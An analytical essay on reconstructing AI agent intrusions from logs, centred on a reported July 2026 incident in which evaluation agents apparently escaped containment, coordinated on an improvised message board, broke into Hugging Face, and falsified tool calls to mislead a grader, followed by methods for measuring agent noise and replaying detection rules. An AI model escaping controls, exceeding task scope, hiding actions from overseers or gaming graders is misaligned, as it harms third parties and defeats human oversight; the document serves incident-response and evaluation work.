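The proof was still in the logs, so collecting more records would not have fixed these losses. In 72.7 percent of them, the model's searches had not returned sufficient evidence. In the other 27.3 percent, the searches had returned it, but the model left it out of the citations. Additional records can also make the search harder. In a comparison restricted to actions whose proof was identical in both conditions, all five GPT models found more evidence when they had only endpoint records.

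A practical solution is to store both kinds of record and investigate more than once, for example with the host records alone and then with everything. Together, the two sets of reports supported about 36 of the 100 actions, compared with 27.5 from the full records alone. Some of this gain may come from chance, since two investigations of the same records would probably also differ. The logs are simulated, so the exact percentages may not apply to a real range.

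### Checking a reconstruction

Every claim needs to cite a specific record, and a program should verify that the record exists. Claims without sufficient proof belong in a separate list of open questions. Tying claims to evidence also seems to improve the reconstruction. In a test on 12 DiagChain cases, Liu and colleagues had a model keep a running list of steps with evidence for each and recheck unsupported ones. Compared with search alone, this raised the share of steps in the right order from 76 to 94 percent and cut the share of found evidence that the model failed to use from 31 to 5 percent.

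A citation can be real and still not support the claim, so a second analyst should judge the most important steps without seeing the first analyst's conclusions. Milner and colleagues had security researchers do this for 92 attempts. The researchers agreed with 93.5 percent of the verdicts that a flag was earned and 86.7 percent of the verdicts that the agent had shown no exploit. The no-exploit verdicts need more attention, because a wrong one would take away a success that the agent had earned.

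Errors are hard to notice without an independent second check. One author compared all 849 steps in DiagChain's reference answers with the source records and found nothing to correct, but nobody independently checked whether that author had missed anything. Even careful people can disagree. In a study by Anand and colleagues, two researchers rated models' explanations on a five-point scale, and their agreement was only moderate, although their scores were within one point of each other 93.3 percent of the time.

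A second model is a cheaper but weaker check. In AuditBench, 350 false alarms came from only one or two of the five models, so comparing models would expose many of them. It would miss mistakes that most models share, such as trusting suspicious names.

The evaluator also needs to test the whole procedure against a known attack. A colleague can run a scripted attack in the same range, list every action and its result, and give the analyst only the captured telemetry. If the script contains 40 actions and the analyst reports 42, of which 36 are correct, the analyst has found 90 percent of the actions, and 86 percent of the reported actions are real. The script should include failed attempts. Some test recordings should contain no attack, because otherwise an analyst or model that always reports one would score too high.

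## One intrusion reconstructed from four bodies of evidence

Four parties reconstructed the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face from different records. There was no known correct account to test them against, as there is for a scripted attack, but a reader can check each reconstruction against the others.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent a software flaw and asks it to exploit that flaw. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents got around the controls meant to keep them offline and exchanged messages on an improvised board inside OpenAI's systems. They inferred that Hugging Face might host material about their tasks. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet. On 11 July, agents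 ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers, and by early the next morning they had administrative access to several groups of machines. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own.

Hugging Face published its timeline on 27 July. OpenAI's report came out on 26 August, together with a separate one by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A group of outside researchers followed on 25 September.

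These accounts partly rely on one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the METR and Redwood report, takes some technical details of the attack from the two companies' timelines. OpenAI's report draws partly on the METR and Redwood investigation. Where the reports agree on one of these details, they may be relying on a single source.

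### The attacker's commands

Hugging Face's main evidence came from a machine that belonged to neither company, a *sandbox* (an isolated environment for running code) that a customer had rented from the cloud provider Modal. The agents had taken over the sandbox and launched much of the attack from it. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company recovered the actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, apparently this one. The logs run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

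Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), gives the exact total as 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters, or just under three actions per cluster. The daily counts below, from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), add up to that total.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Getting out of the sandbox and setting up remote control |
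| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Moving through Hugging Face's servers and network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data out, securing lasting access and cleaning up |

According to METR, an agent first read files from a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 on 11 July. The 4,914 actions of the first two days, or 28 percent of the total, therefore came before the break-in. The last recovered action came 2.4 days after that first read. This is consistent with Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which puts the time inside its infrastructure at roughly two and a half days.

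The number of actions measures effort rather than damage. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, most of the 17,600 actions failed. It also describes a command with the setting "DryRun=True", which simulates an action without carrying it out.

Hugging Face used language models to read so many commands quickly. It first tried leading models through their developers' services, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Agents built on GLM-5.2 reconstructed the timeline and separated real damage from decoy activity in hours, a job that Hugging Face says would usually take days. METR later ran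 into similar filters at OpenAI, which let the team use a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them. Evaluators who plan to analyse attack runs with a model should therefore test beforehand whether it will accept the material.

To match commands in the sandbox to their effects, Hugging Face needed details that appeared both there and in its own systems. The disclosure mentions one, the credentials that the attackers had touched, which the analysis agents also mapped. Credentials are a useful link because the sandbox command shows which one an attacking agent tried, and the service that received it can log whether it was accepted.

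This record contains only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and some activity took other routes. OpenAI reports that on 12 July an agent used the sandbox to download a 731 MB private file, and that an agent downloaded the same file again that evening by a route that did not depend on the sandbox. The sandbox's log would be of little use for reconstructing the second download.

Claims about what the attackers didn't do need similar care. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that nothing left the network.

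### Alerts that nobody connected

OpenAI had evidence of a problem 11 days before the events that led to the intrusion. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged port scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also found that the agents were using an internal package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

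The sensor had worked, and the responders had identified the right evaluation. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the messages between agents at the time.

The agents' traffic grew until the package server failed late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found that somebody had gained administrator access to the server. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI fixed the flaw that had given the agents this access and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but the agents then found a different flaw.

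It isn't clear how much of the earlier message board survives. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, but Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI assured them the move to a fresh server on 6 July erased all the messages. The METR team saw only one transcript from before that date, so its account of the agents' earlier cooperation rests on very little evidence.

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, the monitoring tool flagged unusual requests connected with the package server's accounts. Nothing in that alert indicated a link to Hugging Face. While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found that the agents had been storing files in a user's account at an outside storage service ("Organization 1" in the report).

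On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files from that account and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Three details then matched:

- **Credentials:** Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion.
- **Hostname:** The name of OpenAI's package server had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.
- **Storage account:** Hugging Face had come across the same Organization 1 account.

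The matching credentials suggested a link but did not prove one, because some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed on the internet, where two unrelated attackers could have found them. A hostname alone would also have been ambiguous, since a server in an attacker's traffic may belong to another victim. But two unrelated attackers are very unlikely to share the credentials, the server and the storage account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised the two incidents were one.

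Neither company had made this connection from its own records. Hugging Face could see the damage but didn't know whose model had caused it. OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving but not that they had broken into Hugging Face. An evaluator can shorten this stage by keeping a searchable list of the range's hostnames, outgoing addresses and planted credentials, so that an outsider who reports one of them gets an answer the same day.

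OpenAI's report gives the most detailed account of the damage. Agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets at Hugging Face, gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single worker to having administrative access across several groups of machines. The report attributes most of this to the research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

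OpenAI was investigating its own failure, so it had an interest in what the account said. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and it concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Its account also changed as the work went on. SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) covers an August conference talk, given three weeks before the full report came out, in which two OpenAI employees described the message board.

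### Transcripts without times

The METR and Redwood team had the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face lacked. Its three members spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the message board.

The team had to reconstruct the board separately. OpenAI's copy of the relevant storage area contained about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million began with the prefix agents used to mark their messages, and most of those were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. After reassembling the fragments, the team counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. It estimates that the entries it couldn't classify bring the total to over 70,000.

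The team concluded from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Agents assigned work to one another, and a few acted as coordinators. Many recognised that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their tasks. The team found at most six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one.

To put these events in order, the team needed to know when each action took place, but the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. OpenAI said it couldn't recover the missing times within the time and computing power available. The team therefore looked for moments when an agent had happened to see a clock, for example because it asked its machine for the date. It then estimated the times of the steps in between:

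t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × k / n

Here t₁ and t₂ are two known times, n is the number of steps between them, and k is the number of steps from t₁ to the action in question. Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:30 at step 260. The estimated time of step 220 is 14:10, because the agent had taken 20 of the 60 steps by then.

The formula treats all steps as equally long. If the first of those 60 steps was a scan that took 25 minutes, the agent reached step 220 at about 14:27, and the estimate is 17 minutes too early.

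To measure the error, the team hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 percent of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. These results make the estimates look more accurate than they are, because known times tend to occur close together and the test therefore provides little information about long stretches without any.

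OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions. For ten of these, the agent had seen a clock, and the team's times were right to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between clock readings, and the team's estimates were right to within a few minutes. This check against an outside record is useful but small. Even if ten randomly chosen estimates are all good, as many as a quarter of all estimates could still be bad (at the 95 percent confidence level).

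The reconstructed times are accurate enough to show the day, and usually the hour, when a group of agents changed direction, but not which of two agents made a discovery first if the discoveries were a minute apart. In one case, an agent seemed to have altered its record before the message board existed, which the team attributed to a probable error in the timing or the classification.

### How much of the activity the transcripts covered

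On the team's first visit, OpenAI provided about 285 of the 1,300 transcripts the team eventually had, selected by searching for signs of known intrusion steps. To find out what was missing, the team drew 100 random messages from the board on its second visit and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those to a transcript.

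In a later search, OpenAI traced six of the 15. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25 percent to their authors. From this it estimated that the set the team had used for its early conclusions contained about 30 percent of the agents' activity.

This is a common risk when people select records by searching for what they already know. Such a search finds the agents that carried out known steps but misses those that coordinated, did research or tried something else. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler criterion and supplied the 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts that mentioned the board's location, some of which had been in the earlier set.

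The team then traced a new random sample of 100 messages. An analysis agent found the exact tool call behind 93 of them. For six more, it found the agent or script that had probably written the message but not when it did so, mostly because that part of the transcript was missing. The report's breakdown of these six lists seven, so one case probably appears twice. The agent found no author for the remaining message.

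Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90 percent of it. The estimate of the agents' share is slightly too confident, because 99 successes out of 100 are also consistent with a true share of 94 or 95 percent. The estimate of transcript coverage fits the sample, which is consistent with a true figure between about 86 and 97 percent.

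Both estimates cover only messages on the main board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, including through files on outside services. The team's searches suggest that these messages were a small minority of the traffic, but the team could not randomly sample channels it had not found.

OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system it ran on and so could have edited or deleted messages. The team saw agents attempt this earlier without success. It thinks it unlikely that anyone changed the copy materially, but it can't rule this out. A copy made on 13 July would have left less room for doubt.

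### Falsified entries and unreliable readers

Agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, or over 7 percent, to mislead the automated grader, which they wrongly expected to read the transcripts. All the cases the team found were small, obvious tests, and the rest of each transcript may be accurate.

The team can't rule out subtler falsification, because a successful case would be hard to find in the transcript. It looked for falsified calls mainly by having a model read the same transcripts that the agents had altered. Comparing the transcripts with host audit logs or packet captures would be a stronger test, but the team had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request it.

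Nobody could have read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The team ran 12 searches for specific kinds of behaviour across the whole set, then had other agents examine the results and write summaries, which totalled well over a thousand pages.

The analysis agents made mistakes that the team sometimes noticed only much later. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. The team found them only on its third visit, when it followed up on that search and added one for tampering.

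The analysis agents were also too charitable. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis agent's summary didn't make the deception clear. This bias is worse than random error because reading more summaries doesn't correct it. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had lied to them about the other agents. An investigator can reduce this risk by using a model from a different developer, at least for a second reading of the most important transcripts.

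The team estimates that it used about $400,000 in computing credits, or about $300 per transcript. Storing the complete record of a run would cost about $12 a month at the prices assumed earlier.

### Who set the limits

OpenAI did not pay the team but provided the credits for free. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise extended, and how OpenAI had investigated the problem and planned to fix it. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, although METR's July proposal had included that question.

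OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them to be published, and the team had to paraphrase the rest. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

A serious objection to this arrangement is that the company under investigation chose the period, supplied the evidence and decided what the public could read, so an outsider can't tell whether a different question or other records would have led to different conclusions. Wijk and colleagues also write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

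The team viewed the access favourably, describing OpenAI as very forthcoming and the exercise as an excellent precedent. How OpenAI handled the transcripts partly supports this view. It repeated the team's test, confirmed that most of the activity was missing and then supplied a nearly complete set. If OpenAI had wanted to hide the agents' reasoning, it could have stopped after the first visit. But this is evidence only about the questions the agreement covered. On the excluded questions, readers have to rely on OpenAI's word, because the team neither saw OpenAI's report before publication nor checked its claims.

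### Code left in public links

The fourth reconstruction needed no permission from either company. Three engineers at Parse, a start-up that turns websites into data for developers, suspected that the agents had used its service. The agents hadn't, but the engineers found other traces of them while searching public links. According to DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*, the agents created nearly a million shortened web addresses between 9 and 13 July and stored pieces of information in them.

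The engineers and five other researchers joined these pieces together. Infobae's *Ataque de IA a Hugging Face* (2026) puts the result at about 60,000 programs and messages, which works out at about 17 links for each. The team's own report, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, comes with a redacted dataset that anyone can download, so readers can check its interpretations against the evidence. They can't do this with the METR report.

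A recovered program shows what its author wanted to happen. It had an effect only if something opened the links, all the pieces loaded in the right order, the program ran without an error, and the target accepted what it sent. The stored code looks the same whether or not any of this happened, and it could be a draft that the agent replaced a minute later. Most of the actions that Hugging Face recovered had failed, so it would be unwise to assume that most of these programs worked.

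The agents tried, for example, to open new Hugging Face accounts. The site uses a captcha, a test meant to keep out automated programs, and the researchers found that agents had tried to build captcha solvers. The code is clear evidence of the plan, but OpenAI told the METR team that it had seen no agent succeed in creating an account.

The evidence on Hugging Face's internal messages is stronger. *Swarm traces* states in a heading that agents accessed and searched the company's Slack, which staff use for messaging. DT Next says it is unclear whether the attempts to search and download private messages succeeded. OpenAI's report, published a month earlier, lists Hugging Face's messaging platform among the services the research model accessed. Together, these sources make access very likely but don't establish which messages the agents read.

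A link containing a row from a private database would be better evidence, because it would show that some earlier command had worked, though not which one.

Other outsiders have studied what the agents left behind. The security company HiddenLayer examined files in publicly accessible repositories without running any of them. That was sensible with attack tools, but it leads to the same difficulty, because reading a program to see what it would do doesn't show what it actually did.

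OpenAI said it had not yet been able to review the Parse report, but the activity was consistent with what it was already investigating. It expected its checks and its notices to affected third parties to take months. OpenAI's statement modestly supports the finding that the links came from its agents, but it doesn't support any individual claim about what those agents achieved.

### Where the accounts differ

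The accounts differ most clearly on the motive. In the passage Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says it believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. METR's account is better supported because the team could read the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face's conclusion was still reasonable given the evidence it had, because the agents did download private benchmark files, and the commands for stealing an answer and for studying a grader may be identical.

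Hugging Face also described a single autonomous agent in its timeline, whereas METR counted about 700. Many agents working through one captured sandbox can look like a single attacker, but the transcripts made it possible to tell them apart.

The 17,613 actions Hugging Face counted average only about 25 for each of the 700 agents, which is very few for agents that ran for hours or days. Some agents took part only briefly, and the two investigations counted different kinds of units, but the average still suggests that much of the work behind the attack, such as planning, testing and sharing results, took place where Hugging Face had no records.

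OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues at METR mention two working ones. The difference remains unexplained, but OpenAI may have counted every credential the agent found and METR only those the agent could use.

Elsewhere, one source helps explain a pattern in another. Hugging Face's daily count halved between 11 and 12 July. The transcripts show that a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but doesn't know which. Without the transcripts, an analyst might have taken the drop as a sign that the attackers had met resistance or reached their goal. The message board's traffic also peaked on 11 July, so records from two different companies show the attack peaking on the same day.

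| Evidence | What it could establish alone | What investigators needed other evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Commands from the outside sandbox (Hugging Face) | What the agents tried from there, and when | Their reasons, their number and the effects of most commands |
| Hugging Face's own systems | That someone had broken in, and which internal data and credentials they had reached | Whose agents they were |
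| OpenAI's alerts, preserved storage and files from the outside account | That its agents had broken out and held Hugging Face credentials, and how early OpenAI could have acted | That this was the intrusion Hugging Face had disclosed |
| Transcripts (METR and Redwood) | Why agents joined, and that many knew the attack was out of scope | Exact times, and whether a falsified tool call had really run |
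| Message board (METR and Redwood) | How agents divided the work and passed on discoveries | Whether the results they reported to each other were true |
| Public links (outside researchers) | What programs the agents wrote, in a form that anyone can check | Whether a program ran and what it achieved |

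## Measuring how noisy an agent was

OpenAI's agents were noisy enough that its monitoring flagged their port scans two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. To compare agents, an evaluator needs to measure how noisy each one was. This is easy to get wrong, because the activity an agent causes, the activity recorders store and the activity that raises an alert can differ widely.

Suppose an agent tries 200 passwords on a file server whose audit buffer is too small:

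| Quantity | In this example | What it depends on besides the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Activity caused | 200 login attempts | How the target responds, for example by locking the account |
| Activity recorded | 170 failed logins in the log | Which recorders are running, where they are and how much they lose |
| Activity that raised an alert | One alert about repeated failed logins | The detection rules and how the product groups events |

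An agent that made only 20 attempts could also have raised one alert.

Some kinds of activity are also harder to record than others. *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights* (2025) used a language model to infer an attacker's tactics from network telemetry. The model did well on reconnaissance and data collection but worse on behaviour that happens mostly on the machines, such as securing lasting access. If an evaluator has only network records, an agent that scans a lot will therefore seem noisier than one that changes many settings on machines it already controls.

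### Why an alert count is not enough

An alert count depends on the alerting rules in force on the day of the run. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise in which a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access to a staging copy of AISI's platform, and one attack they found chained five steps to reach other users' data.

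A more advanced system also monitored the agents, combining scans of the cloud environment with a small sensor on the machines. It flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected traffic from the staging environment. How noisy the agents seemed therefore depended on which system an evaluator consulted. AISI doesn't report how many alerts the advanced system raised or how much of the activity they covered, so the exercise doesn't provide a detection rate.

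Differences between detection products are normal. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a study of three vendors' rule sets, which covered only about 48 to 55 percent of the techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue. Even if a rule covers a technique, it may miss some ways of carrying it out. A vendor's update can therefore change an agent's alert count even when the agent hasn't changed.

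### Measures from stored telemetry

With a full record, an evaluator can calculate several measures, most of which don't depend on detection rules:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Excess events per completed step | Subtract the average number of events in runs without an agent, then divide by the steps completed | Has no value if the agent completes no steps |
| Failed logins | Count rejected logins in the targets' logs and subtract the usual number | Misses an agent that uses only passwords it has found |
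| Distinct host and port pairs contacted | Count each combination of destination address and port once | Ignores how often the agent connected |
| Share of steps that left at least one record | Divide the steps with a record by all steps in the reconstruction | Is close to 100 percent for any agent if the range records everything |
| Time from first recorded trace to first alert | Subtract the time of the agent's first record from the time of the first alert it caused | Depends on the detection rules |

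These measures are best reported separately because they capture different behaviour. An agent that scans 1,000 ports on one server contacts 1,000 host and port pairs and causes no failed logins, while one that guesses 1,000 passwords on one SSH server contacts a single pair and causes 1,000 failed logins.

The evaluator should calculate the share of the agent's steps that were recorded, first using all the range's recorders and then using only those an ordinary company would have. The first figure tests the range's recorders, and the second estimates how much a real defender could have seen. The list of steps has to come partly from the transcript, because a list built only from telemetry would omit every step the recorders missed.

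If no alert fires, the evaluator should report "no alert in 15 hours" rather than leave the run out. Otherwise the average will include only the runs that were detected, and detection will look faster than it was.

Dividing excess events by completed steps makes capable agents look quieter. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, with 10 million tokens on a 32-step range, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. If each had caused 1,500 excess events, GPT-4o would have caused 882 per step and Opus 4.6 only 153. This fairly compares how much evidence the agents leave per step of progress, but a defender would have the same total evidence against both, so the evaluator should report the total as well. The token budgets should also match, because an agent with more tokens has more time to make both progress and noise.

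These measures cover how much evidence an agent leaves or how soon it causes an alert, but even a little evidence can reveal a lot about the agent. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes how to infer an attacker's model and scaffold from choices recorded on the target, such as the usernames and passwords it tries. An agent that makes only three login attempts might look quiet on every measure and still reveal its model through those choices.

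### Subtracting the background

To calculate the excess, the evaluator first runs the same range several times without an agent. The formula is

excess events per step = (E − B) / s

where E is the number of events in the attack run, B is the mean number in the runs without an agent, and s is the number of steps the agent completed. If the baseline mean is 12,000 events and an attack run with ten completed steps produces 13,500, the result is

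(13,500 − 12,000) / 10 = 150 excess events per step

The baseline runs need the same machines, simulated users, recorder settings and length as the attack run. They should also start at the same time of day, because a nightly backup that falls in only one of the runs would distort the result.

The background varies even if all these conditions match. Suppose five baseline runs produced 11,400, 11,700, 12,000, 12,300 and 12,600 events. Their mean is 12,000 and their standard deviation σ is 474. If the counts roughly follow a normal distribution, the margin of error for the excess in one attack run is

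t × σ × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of baseline runs, and t is a factor from a statistical table (2.78 for five runs at 95 percent confidence). The 1 under the root accounts for the background's own variation during the attack run, which nobody can observe directly.

The margin is about 1,440 events, so the agent caused between 60 and 2,940 excess events, or 6 to 294 per step. The evaluator can conclude that the agent probably caused some extra activity, but not that it was quieter than an agent with 200 excess events per step.

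With 20 baseline runs and the same standard deviation, the range would narrow to between 48 and 252 per step. Further baseline runs would hardly help, because the background in the single attack run would still be unknown. Averaging several attack runs or counting kinds of event that are rare in the background would help more. For example, if each baseline run contains between two and six failed logins and the attack run contains 240, the agent almost certainly caused nearly all of the 240.

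Attacks also vary from run to run. Prinos and Brush ran an automated attack four times against the same laboratory network before turning on any extra defences. Their combined records of attack and defence contained 1,475, 1,790, 3,136 and 3,479 events, so the largest count was 2.4 times the smallest. Comparing two agents from one run each would therefore be unreliable.

Subtraction can also underestimate noise. If the agent crashes a busy web server, the server stops producing its usual events, and the excess may be negative. To notice this, the evaluator can subtract the background separately for each machine and type of event. The evaluator can also count the events from the agent's own processes and their descendants, which needs no baseline. That count leaves out records that other programs create in response to the agent, such as a server's log of rejected logins.

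### Lessons from a commercial product

In a study published in June 2026, Prinos and Brush compared an attacker's own log with the records of Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial EDR product. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated penetration-testing product sold by the researchers' employer, Horizon3.ai, and the language models were the defenders. The study is therefore useful for understanding the telemetry but provides little evidence about how noisy language-model attackers are.

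Seven of the laboratory network's eight machines ran Windows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller security model from Cisco chose which of Defender's optional protections to turn on, and NodeZero then attacked again. Over nine days, the researchers ran 20 attacks and compared about 2,388 attacker actions with 207,000 Defender records.

**Defender's telemetry is made for analysts.** For one family of rules, Microsoft reports each process at most once an hour and gives only the time of the first event. This saves analysts from reading hundreds of duplicates, but it makes the event count nearly useless for measuring noise. An agent that triggers a rule 500 times in an hour through one process looks the same as an agent that triggers it once.

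Even the unusually low counts were misleading. One rule, meant to stop the theft of passwords from Windows memory, fired 55 times while NodeZero made 370 such attempts. The rule may have caught none of them, so these counts can't be read as a 15 percent detection rate. It logged no block within 60 seconds of a matching attempt. The paper gives two different breakdowns of the 55 events, and in both, most came from an ordinary Windows service process. The hourly timestamps make it hard to rule out that some of the blocks were genuine.

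The attacker's log also contained 15 actions that Defender had apparently stopped, but Defender's records included a matching block for only 13 of them. With so few cases, the true share of missing blocks could be from 2 to 40 percent. Still, the two missing blocks show why an evaluator should check a product's records against the attacker's log.

**Evaluators need to attribute each block to the component that made it.** Defender has an automatic layer that restricts user accounts it flags as compromised, in addition to the rules an operator turns on. In the attacks after the baseline runs, rules chosen by the language models made 51 of the 4,758 blocks, or about 1 percent, and the automatic layer made the rest. An evaluator who reported only the total would credit the models with blocks the automatic layer made.

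**The product's behaviour changes during the test.** In a baseline attack on 18 May, the automatic layer made 111 blocks. Two days later, it made 991 with the same settings. If an evaluator had tested one agent on each day, the agent tested later would have looked about nine times as noisy. Some of the increase may have come from NodeZero, which doesn't take exactly the same path every time.

Earlier runs can also affect later ones. Alerts left over from one attack raised the machines' risk scores, and Defender then cut off several later attacks so early that they produced almost no data. After the second pair of trials, Prinos and Brush began clearing alerts and risk scores more thoroughly, and the automatic layer made only 2 and 71 blocks in the next two baseline attacks.

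An evaluator can reduce these problems by resetting the product between runs, testing the agents in random order, and repeating the same scripted attack throughout. If the script's alert count changes, the product has probably changed. The study covers only one product and one small network, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. But Microsoft documents the hourly reporting as part of the product's design.

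### Replaying detection rules

*Replay* means running detection rules over stored packets and logs to find out what the rules would have caught. Because the recorded attack stays the same, any difference in alerts between rule sets comes from the rules. Replay is particularly useful for ranges without defensive tools, such as those used for most of AISI's published results.

The evaluator runs the rules from the day of the attack, then the current ones. The program that runs them has to use the stored timestamps as its clock. Otherwise, if it reads an hour of logs in ten seconds, a rule for five failed logins in one minute may fire on attempts that were spread over half an hour.

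In an invented run with 40 actions, the result might be:

| | New rules raise an alert | New rules raise no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules raise an alert | 5 actions | 1 action |
| Old rules raise no alert | 10 actions | 24 actions |

The new rules catch 15 actions, compared with 6 for the old ones. They miss one action that the old rules catch, perhaps because someone turned off a rule that caused too many false alarms. Neither set catches the remaining 24 actions, which are good candidates for new rules. Anyone who writes rules for these actions should test them on other runs, since a rule written after studying an attack will nearly always catch that attack.

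The evaluator should also replay the rules over runs without an agent to count false alarms. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measures the share of attacks that raise at least one alert, the share of alerts that concern an attack, and the number of false alarms per day. The first two are measured separately because a system may miss most attacks even if 97 percent of its alerts concern one. The paper also measures how many of an attack's events the alerts retrieve, since they may show an analyst only a small part of the intrusion.

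Replay can also test what happens after an alert, since an agent can raise one and still go unnoticed. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) replays a company's telemetry through a live SIEM, a system that collects and searches an organisation's logs and alerts. Language-model systems investigated 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack scenario. All the existing approaches missed at least 40.4 percent of the alerts that belonged to the attack. The paper's own system missed 3.1 percent and passed 18.4 percent of all alerts to human analysts.

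Commercial EDR products are harder to use in a replay because they watch live machines, and part of their detection may run on the vendor's servers, where the evaluator can't restore an old version. Prinos and Brush turned off Defender's cloud-based protection during their tests because Microsoft can change it at any time. Replay works best with rules that the evaluator can store with the run.

The main limit of replay is that a defender who acted on an alert would have changed the rest of the run. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* shows how large this change can be. In one scenario, a defender tripled the time to compromise. In another, a defender blocked the attacker after 48 minutes, and the attacker spent the next six hours looking for other ways in. A recording of an undefended run would include neither the block nor the search that followed.

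An evaluator who replays the telemetry through detection rules can claim that a rule would have fired at 14:03, after the fourth of ten steps, but not that a defender would have prevented the other six. The number of steps completed before the first alert is a useful result because the defender could not yet have changed that part of the run. Later alerts are less informative because, if a defender had responded to the first one, the agent might never have reached those steps or might have used different methods.

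### How noisy agents have been so far

The attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* was told to work slowly and blend in with normal traffic, but its port scans and password guessing still raised large numbers of alerts. Instructions to be stealthy therefore don't show that an agent was stealthy.

The study tested two defender models against the same attacker model, Opus 4.6. The smaller defender, alias2-mini, comes from Alias Robotics, which employs several of the researchers. Each row describes one run:

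| Network | Defender | Recorded activity | Detection after the attacker started | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 6,192 SSH password attempts | About 2 hours | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | No comparable count | About 20 minutes | 11 of 13 |
| Hospital operator and government agency | Opus 4.6 | 4,157 alerts | 32 minutes | 0 of 15 |
| Hospital operator and government agency | alias2-mini | About 65 SSH attempts and thousands on other services | Never | 0 of 15 |

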